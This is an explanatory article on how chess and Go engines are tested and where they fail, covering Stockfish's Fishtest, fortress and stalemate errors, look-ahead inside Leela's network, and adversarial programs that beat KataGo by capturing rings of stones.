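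Jones had expected search to need much less computing than training, because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's play over all the positions that might arise. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

Strength in these experiments rose smoothly with compute, and a program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work by Neumann and Gros, who found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. But the exchange rate treats two programs as equal if their Elo ratings are equal, even if one still depends heavily on the search in a few positions.

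### Chess and Go without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a chess program that uses a large transformer and no search. The training positions came from up to 10 million Lichess games. For each position, Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, and the network learned to predict this estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program evaluates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

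The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but it did not match Stockfish. Memorised answers can't explain much of the model's strength, because only 1.33% of the puzzles in one test overlapped with the training data. The overlap for ordinary test positions was 14.7%, mostly from early in the game.

The design also has two specific weaknesses. First, the network receives the current position without the moves that led to it, so it can't detect repetition. Chess allows a draw when the same position occurs three times, so the network can turn a win into a draw by repeating moves. Second, the training target is the chance of winning. When ten moves all win 99% of the time, a move that forces mate scores about the same as one that makes no progress, so the network can keep choosing moves that make no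 progress. Even a short search with a record of the game would detect the repetition or the mate.

Some recent evidence suggests that a Go program can also do without search in training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents QZero, whose single network learns the value of each move from stored games of self-play. It started from scratch and played at about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics processors. Some of the strength of networks like AlphaGo Zero's may therefore come from playing a great many games rather than from copying search. Search still appears to greatly reduce the computation needed for training. QZero's training took roughly 1,060 processor-days, while KataGo used fewer than 570 to surpass Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. The comparison is rough because the processors were different.

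### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays well without search could be relying on a large collection of rules of thumb, or it could be working out future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela's policy network works out future moves. The network, a transformer, keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can examine what it has stored about a particular square.

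In one test they altered the network's internal numbers for one square at a time and watched how its choice of move changed. Altering the numbers for squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect. They also found parts of the network that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that reads the internal numbers, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

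The first test is the most persuasive, because a probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses. All three tests used carefully chosen positions. Jenner and colleagues selected tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves, so their results show that look-ahead occurs in some positions, but not how common it is.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. But this behaviour depended heavily on the position, which suggests that training has transferred parts of a search that work only in some situations.

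*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favors the right move partway through its computation but not in its final answer. It repeats the earlier tests on these puzzles and concludes that the network's learned preferences override the look-ahead, rather than the look-ahead itself failing. A network can apparently work out a winning continuation and still give it a low probability. The search receives only this final probability. If it is as low as the 0.001 in the earlier example of AlphaZero's selection formula, the search may never try the move in 800 visits.

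### Strength against which opponents?

In what looks like the hardest possible test in the Hex results, Jones's best programs did about as well over 128 games as MoHex, which can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Without special rules to balance the game, the first player always wins Hex with perfect play, so only the games in which a program moves first can reveal its mistakes. A program that won all 64 of these could still have a true loss rate of up to about 5% in such games, at the usual 95% confidence level.

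More games would shrink this figure, but a perfect opponent is also not necessarily the hardest test. When MoHex moves second against correct play, all its replies lose, so perfect play ranks them equally and MoHex doesn't favor the ones this particular network would misjudge. An opponent that makes objectively worse moves but targets the network's weaknesses could win more often.

When a game's exact values are known, a network can be tested without an opponent. Boige and colleagues use Connect Four, 7×7 Hex and a set of artificial games for this reason, comparing AlphaZero's game-result targets with values from one-ply look-ahead and checking the networks' scores and choices against the correct ones. The result still depends on which positions they check, and an average over those positions can hide a rare mistake, as a rating can. Exact values are not available for Othello or 9×9 Go, where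 they measure playing strength against a fixed program called MiniZero. A fixed opponent does not learn from its losses, so it will expose a network's worst mistake only if its usual play happens to lead there.

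## What the records of working engines show

Stockfish's developers test nearly every change to the engine by playing the changed version against the current one, and they publish the results. They did not design these tests to measure how well training on searched scores works, and changes to the network, the search and the program's speed often arrive together. But the record shows what happened to particular errors while the engine's rating kept rising.

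### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* describes a system that spreads the test games over volunteers' computers. Each computer downloads both versions of the engine and a collection of openings, then plays the versions against each other. A change normally has to pass two tests, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. Each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first test, and six times as long in the second. New networks go through the same tests.

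Neither test has a fixed number of games. Fishtest compares two hypotheses about how much the change gains, and stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other. For the slower games, Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the hypotheses as gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points. These are points of normalized Elo, a scale that divides a program's lead by the variation in its results. After N games, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly

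$$\text{LLR} \approx N\,(t_1-t_0)\left(t-\frac{t_0+t_1}{2}\right)$$

Here t is the average score minus one half, divided by the standard deviation of a game's score. The values t₀ and t₁ are what t would be under each hypothesis, calculated by dividing that hypothesis's normalized Elo by 347. The change passes if the total reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19, and fails if it reaches −2.94. As Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains, Fishtest scores games in pairs. Each version plays both sides of the same opening, so an opening that favours White adds little noise to the result.

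A search change known as correction history won 24,626 slow games, lost 24,178 and drew 48,618. That gives t = 0.00957, compared with 0.00144 and 0.00720 under the two hypotheses, and a total log-likelihood ratio of 2.95. The change gained about 1.6 ordinary Elo points and passed after 97,422 slow games and 128,672 fast ones.

Developers who want to remove code have to pass a looser test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and +0.25, because simpler code is worth having even if it doesn't make the engine stronger.

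Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the estimated gains of accepted changes are too high on average, because good luck helps a change pass. For the same reason, it advises developers to give up on an idea after four or five tries. Accepted changes also tend to suit the openings in the test collection and may gain less from other openings.

### Gains from better networks and data

The clearest measurement of how much playing strength a learned evaluator added dates from August 2020, when the developers could run the same engine with either NNUE or its handwritten evaluator. The NNUE version was ahead by 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games and by 89 over 40,000 games on eight processor threads. Later gains are harder to attribute to the evaluator because each release also changed the search.

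| Release | Gain over the previous major version | Changes to the network or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | About 130 | NNUE, with the rest of the engine tuned to it |
| Stockfish 13 | At least 35 | Retraining on billions of positions |
| Stockfish 18 | Up to 46 | Threat inputs, over 100 billion positions from Leela |
| Stockfish 19 | Up to 44 | Pawn-pair inputs, data rescored by one Leela network |

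The figure for version 12 comes from Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, and the others come from Stockfish's announcements. "Up to" means the best result among several test conditions. Even so, a gain of more than 40 Elo points in one release is large for an engine that was already far stronger than any person. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many game pairs against version 18 as it lost.

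Stockfish 15.1 shows how much an evaluator's strength depends on the choice of training positions. Its developers added positions from Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. Such positions had been missing from the training data. The Stockfish project reports that the largest gains came in that game, up to 50 points when the two sides had different arrangements. The new version also improved in standard chess, where it won twice as many game pairs as it lost.

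### Fortresses

A fortress is a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break despite having extra material. Fortresses are hard for any search to handle because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for a long time without losing anything, so every line ends with that side still well ahead in material. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that is 100 plies away when the shuffling starts.

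*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a drawn position from an engine tournament. Stockfish scored it at +7 even after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, which normally means a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. A 240-million-parameter transformer trained for the Leela project scored the position as drawn and found the only move that held the draw, without any search.

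In another tournament game, Leela used a pawn move to trap a white rook. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but it scored its own position as worse only several moves later, and Leela won. Leela did profit from the misjudgement here, although it simply chose the move it scored highest and had no special information about Stockfish's weaknesses.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on versions of a fortress puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. In one, Black has a queen, two rooks and a bishop against a king and some pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pawns. Stockfish did not identify the position as a draw. It did better on related positions where the draw came from stalemate, which a search can find by calculating a few variations.

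Mixing game results into the training target only partly corrects such an error, as in the earlier example of the knight used as bait. Better scores from search would help more. Stockfish now learns from Leela's evaluations, so it may pick up some of Leela's ability to recognise fortresses.

### The small second network

Stockfish 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network for positions where one side had a large material advantage. Such positions are usually easy to judge, and the small network saved time. Fortresses are an exception, and the engine was sending them to its weaker network.

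In May 2026 a developer called anematode removed the small network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) reports that the change failed both tests, even under the looser rules for removing code. It lost about 3 Elo points in fast games and half a point over 386,998 very long ones. But one of the long games contained a fortress that the existing engine misjudged because it sent every position in the fortress to the small network.

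The test results also suggest that the large network's scores were better. Removing the small network slowed the engine by about 2.5%, which should lower its rating by about 5 Elo points in fast games, according to the conversion in Stockfish's *Useful data*. The rating fell by only 3 points, so better evaluation may have added about 2, although the conversion depends on the hardware. The project accepted the loss partly because it no longer wanted to maintain and train two kinds of network. If it had strictly followed the rating tests, it would have kept the small network and its fortress error.

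### Stalemates that ratings barely register

If a player has no legal move and is not in check, the game is a draw by stalemate. A losing player can sometimes force stalemate by sacrificing the last piece that can move. Stockfish was slow to detect these draws, as the developer pb00067 explains in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025). Its quiescence search did not check for stalemate, because checking every position takes too much time. The main search also tended to skip the sacrifice, which looks like a simple loss of material.

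The fix, from April 2025, checks for stalemate in quiescence search when a side has just lost its last queen or rook and has only a king and pawns left. It also stops the main search from skipping certain sacrifices by a player who would welcome a draw. Neither change involves retraining the network.

How quickly Stockfish found a stalemate also depended on its network. In one test position, version 16 found the drawing sacrifice in less than a second. Version 16.1, which introduced the small network, took about a minute and a half, and version 17.1 took three minutes. Over roughly the same period the engine's rating rose, and the Stockfish project reported that version 17 was up to 46 points ahead of version 16. This is only one position, but it shows that an engine can get much worse at a specific task without its rating falling.

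A fix can also help too rarely for a test to detect. In 401,556 slow games, the engine with the stalemate fix won 101,612 and lost 101,776, so the test found no gain. A fix that turned one loss into a draw in every 10,000 games would gain about 0.03 Elo points, and Fishtest would need nearly 90 million games to reduce its margin of error to that size.

The developers got around this by starting games from a collection of positions in which stalemate was likely. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250525-1855* (2025) records that a further change in May 2025 gained 2.3 ± 1.3 points over 10,000 fast games from that collection. In slow games the gain was 0.8 ± 0.8. The developers used the collection again that September to check a simpler version of the code. The collection works well as a test, but someone had to know about the weakness before choosing the positions.

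### Correcting the evaluator during play

Stockfish also adjusts its evaluator while playing. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the first version of the method, which came from another engine, Caissa. Suppose the network scores a position at +1.0 and a search from it returns +0.7. Stockfish records the difference in a table under the position's pawn arrangement, giving more weight to deeper searches. When it evaluates other positions with the same pawn arrangement, it lowers the network's score a little.

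Samuel used a similar difference to change the evaluator's weights permanently, whereas correction history reuses search results temporarily, without changing the network. Its first version could change a score by at most 32 internal units, roughly a tenth of a pawn.

In September 2024 another contributor, Shawn Xu, added tables for other groups of pieces, such as the kings, queens and rooks. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (2024) reports that this version passed its test after only 10,626 slow games, with an estimated gain of about 9 Elo points. A test that ends so quickly probably overstates the gain, but the extra tables clearly helped.

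Stockfish's developers credit correction history and other refinements with making version 18 much better at stalemates and fortresses. The pawns in a fortress often stay put, which helps correction history because a correction found in one line then carries over to the others. But it can only pass on a difference that the search has found between its own score and the network's. If both score a fortress at +7, there is nothing to record until some line reaches the draw.

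### Ladders and the flying dagger

Go programs have had similar trouble with ladders. Whether a ladder works can depend on one stone on the far side of the board, dozens of forced moves away, so a short search can easily get it wrong. This is why the ladder marker that Wu gave KataGo's network is useful. Other special inputs give the number of empty points next to each group of stones and mark areas that are permanently safe.

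The flying dagger is a corner opening with many long, complicated variations. Wang and colleagues list it, along with ladders, as a known weakness of Go programs. They report that KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the opening to the program's training.

The ladder input works anywhere on the board, but it does not necessarily help with other kinds of long forced sequences. Extra training positions can teach the network things that nobody knows how to write as a rule, but the benefit may not extend far beyond similar positions. Both remedies address problems that people had already noticed, as Stockfish's developers had noticed the stalemates.

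### KataGo against exact endgame solutions

Husna and Müller (*Analysing KATAGO*, 2025) looked for mistakes without relying on an opponent to expose them. They used Go endgames in which most of the board is settled and the remaining fights are separate. A solver can analyse each fight exactly and combine the results to find every winning move.

The hardest positions were 22 problems, taken from a book on the mathematics of Go, that White can win by half a point. Husna and Müller also used modified versions of these problems, positions from perfectly played continuations, and smaller endgames made from parts of one problem. They compared a weak KataGo network with one rated about 6,400 points higher on KataGo's own scale. The table gives the percentage of positions where KataGo chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

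| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Perfect continuations | 126 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

A lead of 6,400 points means the weak network would essentially never win a game. Yet the strong network, playing without search, missed about two in five of the hardest problems. Scores in the last two rows are higher partly because those positions often have four to ten winning moves.

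More search did not reliably fix the mistakes. As the limit increased from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one modified problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It also estimated high winning chances for the losing moves, so extra visits did not steer the search toward the right one. In another problem, nearly all the visits went to a losing move after 25,600. Each hard set had only 22 problems, so a handful of positions may account for the fall in the success rate, but in these two cases the search clearly failed to correct its evaluator.

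KataGo, using 500 visits per move, also played the solver. It kept its win in 90.8% of games from the perfect continuations and in every game from the smaller endgames. Many of its mistakes involved long corridors of empty points, where moves differ only slightly in value and the network often preferred a simple capture worth a little less.

These errors are probably difficult to exploit, because an opponent would have to reach an endgame of this unusual kind with the score so close that a tiny mistake decided the game. But they show that a very strong record is poor evidence of perfect play. Husna and Müller cite an earlier case from the board game awari. When researchers solved the game, they found that its two best programs, which people had considered almost perfect, had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

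Elo gains in chess should be read with similar caution. According to Stockfish's figures, access to six-piece endgame tablebases was worth 15.8 Elo points to version 11 but only 2.7 to version 15. Stockfish's endgame play without tablebases has presumably improved, but the 2.7 points measure how often its remaining errors decide games between engines, not how many there are.

### A handicap match in 2026

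In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo (PC Gamer, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*). The Chinese report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) says that in the deciding game Shin had a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

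Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. This was a surprise, since KataGo had won most of its earlier two-stone games against professionals. Wang and colleagues estimated that a 2022 version of KataGo, with only 512 visits per move, was more than 600 Elo points above the best human player, who would score about 3% against it in an even game.

The match is therefore much better evidence of how large a head start the best human player needs than of exploitable errors in KataGo. Shin began the last game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and planned to avoid fights and keep hold of secure territory. KataGo cut the lead by 7 points but still lost. To show an exploitable error, Shin would have had to steer KataGo into a position that it scored as good for itself and then win from there. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened.

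### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A Fishtest match pits Stockfish against a version of itself that usually differs by one change. If both versions misjudge fortresses, neither is likely to aim for one, and when one arises, the error hurts both about equally over many games. Tournaments between different engines are a better test, as the trapped rook shows. But Leela also looks for the best move in general, rather than for positions that Stockfish in particular will misjudge.

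Wang and colleagues point out that people who play against engines online can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same, and that anyone can examine KataGo's code and network. A player who finds a trap can use it again in the next game. On Fishtest, however, a changed version of an engine has to beat the current one from a broad collection of openings, and it gets no extra credit for finding a win that it can repeat.

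## Attacks that find what training missed

Wang and colleagues trained a Go program to find a kind of win that Fishtest doesn't reward, one that works repeatedly against a particular opponent. Their program, the adversary, played only against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary had to place stones or pass like any other player. Its one advantage was being able to run KataGo's network on any position.

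In self-play, a search uses one network for both sides. The adversary's search used its own network for the adversary's moves but drew the replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap fails against the correct reply, but KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of only 5%. An ordinary search that found the correct reply would reject the trap, while the adversary's search would count it as working 95% of the time.

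The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost every game against a strong opponent and had no wins to learn from. The researchers first trained it against a weak network from early in KataGo's training, then moved to later networks as it began to win more than half of its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move.

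The table shows the finished adversary's wins when it used 600 visits per move. The middle column is for a version of KataGo patched against an earlier attack, described below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins, patched KataGo | Adversary's wins, original KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
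| 1 million | – | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | – | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any person at a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The adversary played only 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits, so its true win rate there could be from about 58% to 84%.

The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. Over a month on the online server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Raising its search above 600 visits did not help it against KataGo, so it does not seem to win by looking further ahead.

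Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Most of it went to KataGo's long searches late in the adversary's training. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. A version trained with a little over half the final computing won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

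### The first attack won by passing

An earlier adversary, trained only against KataGo without search, won 99.9% of its games with a much simpler strategy. It secured one corner, left some stones scattered around the large area that KataGo controlled, and waited for KataGo to pass. It then passed too, and two passes in a row end a game of Go. Under the computer rules used for these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no opposing stones, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory.

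In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points, although passing would lose the game by 86 points. The adversary's network predicted these results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge such positions. KataGo's self-play training had probably included very few of them.

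Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting. But KataGo had trained on these computer rules, and the researchers had set it to use them, so its pass was a real mistake. The mistake was also shallow, because a search needs to look only two passes ahead to reach the end of the game, where the rules supply the true score. At 8 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and by 32 visits the attack had stopped working.

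The patch lets KataGo pass only when every legal move it has left is inside its own completely safe territory. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched version. Without search, an older KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training had lost every game even to an opponent that placed stones at random, and the patch ended those losses too. But the patch also created a weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass, which the patch forbids. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, and could beat only the patched version.

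### How a ring of stones gets captured

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and this produced the adversary in the table. It wins by capturing a cyclic group, a connected chain of stones that forms a large ring.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with two separate holes inside it, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

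In this invented position, B is a black stone, W is a white stone, and o and x are empty points:

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  o  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  x  W  .
```

Black's 16 stones form a ring around eight white ones, and more white stones surround the ring. The ring's only liberty is x. If it is Black's turn, a stone at o captures the white stones inside and saves the ring. If Black plays somewhere else, White plays x and captures all 16 stones. (Real rings are usually larger, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12×12.)

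An expert player on the team analysed a game in which KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move, lost to the adversary:

1. White opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board, with too little room for two eyes. By normal standards it is dead. Elsewhere White plays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
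3. Black's stones surround the small group and join up into a ring.
4. From move 74, White uses the apparently dead stones and new ones outside to surround the ring. This takes more than 100 moves, many of which KataGo could afford to ignore if the ring were safe.
5. Until move 189, Black can save the ring with a simple move that even someone a few months into learning Go might find. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White closes the trap.
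6. White captures the ring. The game goes on for another 109 moves after the trap closes, but Black has no way to recover.

In games like this, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### Why KataGo overrates rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks the network learns something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes it passes. The walk ends on most groups, but on a ring it keeps going round and counts the same liberties repeatedly. In the diagram, five laps would turn Black's single liberty into five, making a group on the verge of capture look fairly safe.

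This fits the way KataGo's network processes the board. The network is mainly convolutional, with each layer combining information from neighbouring points. Information about a liberty has to pass through many layers to travel round a ring, and the network may not register when it returns to a point that has already received it. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape.

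Wu estimates that the simple count works on more than 99.9% of the data in natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the ring often has enough real liberties or eyes to survive, so the network still predicts the right result. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method, as with the rare six-move line in the section on theory. Self-play adds to the problem because both copies of KataGo overrate the ring, so neither is likely to attack it.

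Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring with pairs of positions that differed in only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The difference had almost no effect on the score or the best moves, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, rather than the difficulty of the fight around it.

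They also looked inside the network. Each layer produces 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. Moving a stone had no such effect in a control pair where the ring was already broken. The same two or three channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

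These channels clearly respond to rings, but the comparison does not show that they count liberties or cause the misjudgement. The original and later networks had already begun to differ several layers earlier. Convolution cannot be the whole explanation either. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack also works on a transformer-based Go program, which can pass information between distant points in a single layer.

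### Why more search helps so slowly

The passing error disappears with 32 visits, but the ring error can persist with ten million because the search has to reach the capture before it gets an accurate evaluation. Until then, the network scores nearly every position in the tree as a win for KataGo, so averaging those scores does not reveal the danger.

When all the moves from a position have about the same average value, AlphaZero's selection formula divides the visits roughly in proportion to the priors. If White's capture depends on two quiet moves with priors of 0.01 each, only about one visit in 10,000 will follow both. With a third such move, only about one in a million will follow all three. The search also needs time to act on the capture after finding it, because earlier visits keep the average high. After 1,000 visits that scored +0.98 and 100 that ended in a capture worth −1, the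 average is still +0.80.

Win rates alone don't show how much search improves KataGo's judgement, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies without search, and those predictions get less accurate as KataGo searches more. In one experiment, an older adversary that simulated KataGo's full search won all its games, but this method takes far too much computation when KataGo uses many visits.

The researchers therefore took the last winnable positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it more visits. The table shows how many times it preferred a winning move. In the last column, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to win, counting both players' moves.

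| Visits | Ten positions from lost games | Six positions with a quick capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the game) | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search clearly helps, though there are few positions and an expert chose them by hand. The quick captures were no easier to find, which suggests that low priors matter as well as distance. KataGo needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits to solve the last of the six.

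The adversary can also respond to a stronger search by setting deeper traps. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself in 25 games where KataGo used less search, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 games where KataGo used ten million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move in all five.

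The adversary learned these traps gradually. After 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network, when that network played without search, by attacking large groups that were short of liberties. Only some of these groups were rings. The attacks almost never worked when the network searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary came to rely on rings after about 270 million steps, and began winning consistently against long searches only near 500 million steps, when its traps had become deeper.

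One of KataGo's earliest networks became harder to beat as the attack developed. It made more defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group, though it did not seem to detect the danger any better. Stronger networks used those turns to gain points elsewhere. So a habit that loses points in ordinary games can protect a program from this kind of attack.

### People and other programs

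Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate open-source Go program, when each had 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, a page of his game records, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

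The trained adversary won far less often against two other Go programs than against KataGo. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These few wins still reveal a weakness, because both programs were playing at a level where even the best people almost never win.

Wu had tested the other two programs' networks on ring positions a couple of years earlier and found that they had a lot of trouble too, so the low win rates do not mean that these programs handle rings well. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict replies, so it kept getting these opponents' moves wrong. An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the project, thought it had also memorised particular sequences for setting up a ring against KataGo. A person who understands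 the idea can adapt when the opponent plays something else.

Wu knew from earlier tests that Go networks misjudged rings, but rings rarely came up in games. The adversary showed that an opponent could create them on purpose to exploit the error.

### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) to measure exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a program than against perfect play. Poker researchers had estimated this with a short search and simple rules for judging poker hands. Timbers and colleagues replaced these rules with a learned network so that the method would work in other games.

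An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might exist. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), perfect play gives an average result of 0 if both players take each colour equally often. The adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits gives it an average of +0.44, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.44 out of a maximum of 1.

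Timbers and colleagues' adversary won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero for Go when the copy played without search, and 65% when it had 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated the copy's strength in three ways, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol. KataGo at ten million visits is much stronger, but because attacks succeeded against both programs, the problem is unlikely to come from a quirk of KataGo's training.

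The weaknesses may also be different. An early version of the work, *Approximate exploitability* (2020), describes an exploit that depended on passing and scoring at the end of the game, which seems closer to KataGo's passing error than to its trouble with rings. The ring attack on KataGo appeared only after the researchers had blocked the easier passing attack, so an adversary that finds one weakness may stop before it reaches another.

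### Adding useless stones

Finding a position that a program misjudges is easier than steering a game into one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check that each stone was worth no more than a pass and that the player to move had about the same chance of winning as before. Then they looked for additions that made a program choose a losing move or badly misjudge who was ahead.

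In one example, Black could capture a large group of white stones. Adding two useless stones made KataGo, with 50 visits, save four black stones instead and let the white group live. Across 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, adding up to two stones could make KataGo choose a losing move in all 19 games without search and in 13 with 50 visits. It could also make KataGo seriously misjudge the winner in all 19 games without search and in 11 with 50 visits.

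Amateur players who checked a sample of the results quickly agreed that 90% of the added stones were useless. They could recognise all the mistakes made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because search removes the most obvious mistakes first.

The problem is partly that the networks give too much weight to the latest move, which they receive along with the board. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output for a position with its output for the same position after reordering the recent moves. This reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on the network's choice of move from 84% to 58%.

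That result also supports an objection to the experiment. When the attack adds a stone of each colour, the record shows that KataGo has just wasted a move, which it would be unlikely to do in a real game. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a game into the positions they found. They object in turn that the passing attack works only under scoring rules that people don't normally use. This objection doesn't apply to the ring attack.

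The added stones therefore show that a network can make beginner's mistakes in positions very close to ones it handles well, at least with little search. They do not show that these mistakes are exploitable in the sense used here, because an opponent also needs a way to reach the position. The games against KataGo are much stronger evidence of exploitable errors because they were played with ordinary legal moves from an empty board.

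### The missing test in chess

No published experiment, including work from 2025 and 2026, seems to have trained an adversary against a frozen, full-strength copy of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, so it is hard to say how safe today's engines are from such attacks.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether Leela Chess Zero, using 400 visits per position, gives matching evaluations to positions that should have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. A mirrored position should also keep its value. The researchers ran checks like these on 400,000 positions from a database of games, and rotated or reflected another 200,000 invented positions without pawns. (Pawns move in only one direction, so most rotations would change the game.) Such a check can expose an error even when nobody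 knows the correct evaluation, but it misses errors that affect both positions equally, and it doesn't show that an opponent could reach either position.

More recent work with similar methods has mostly tested other kinds of model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) checks whether language models judge transformed chess positions consistently. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary picks legal moves that make a move-predicting model likely to answer with an illegal one. A chess engine cannot make this mistake because it generates its moves from the rules.

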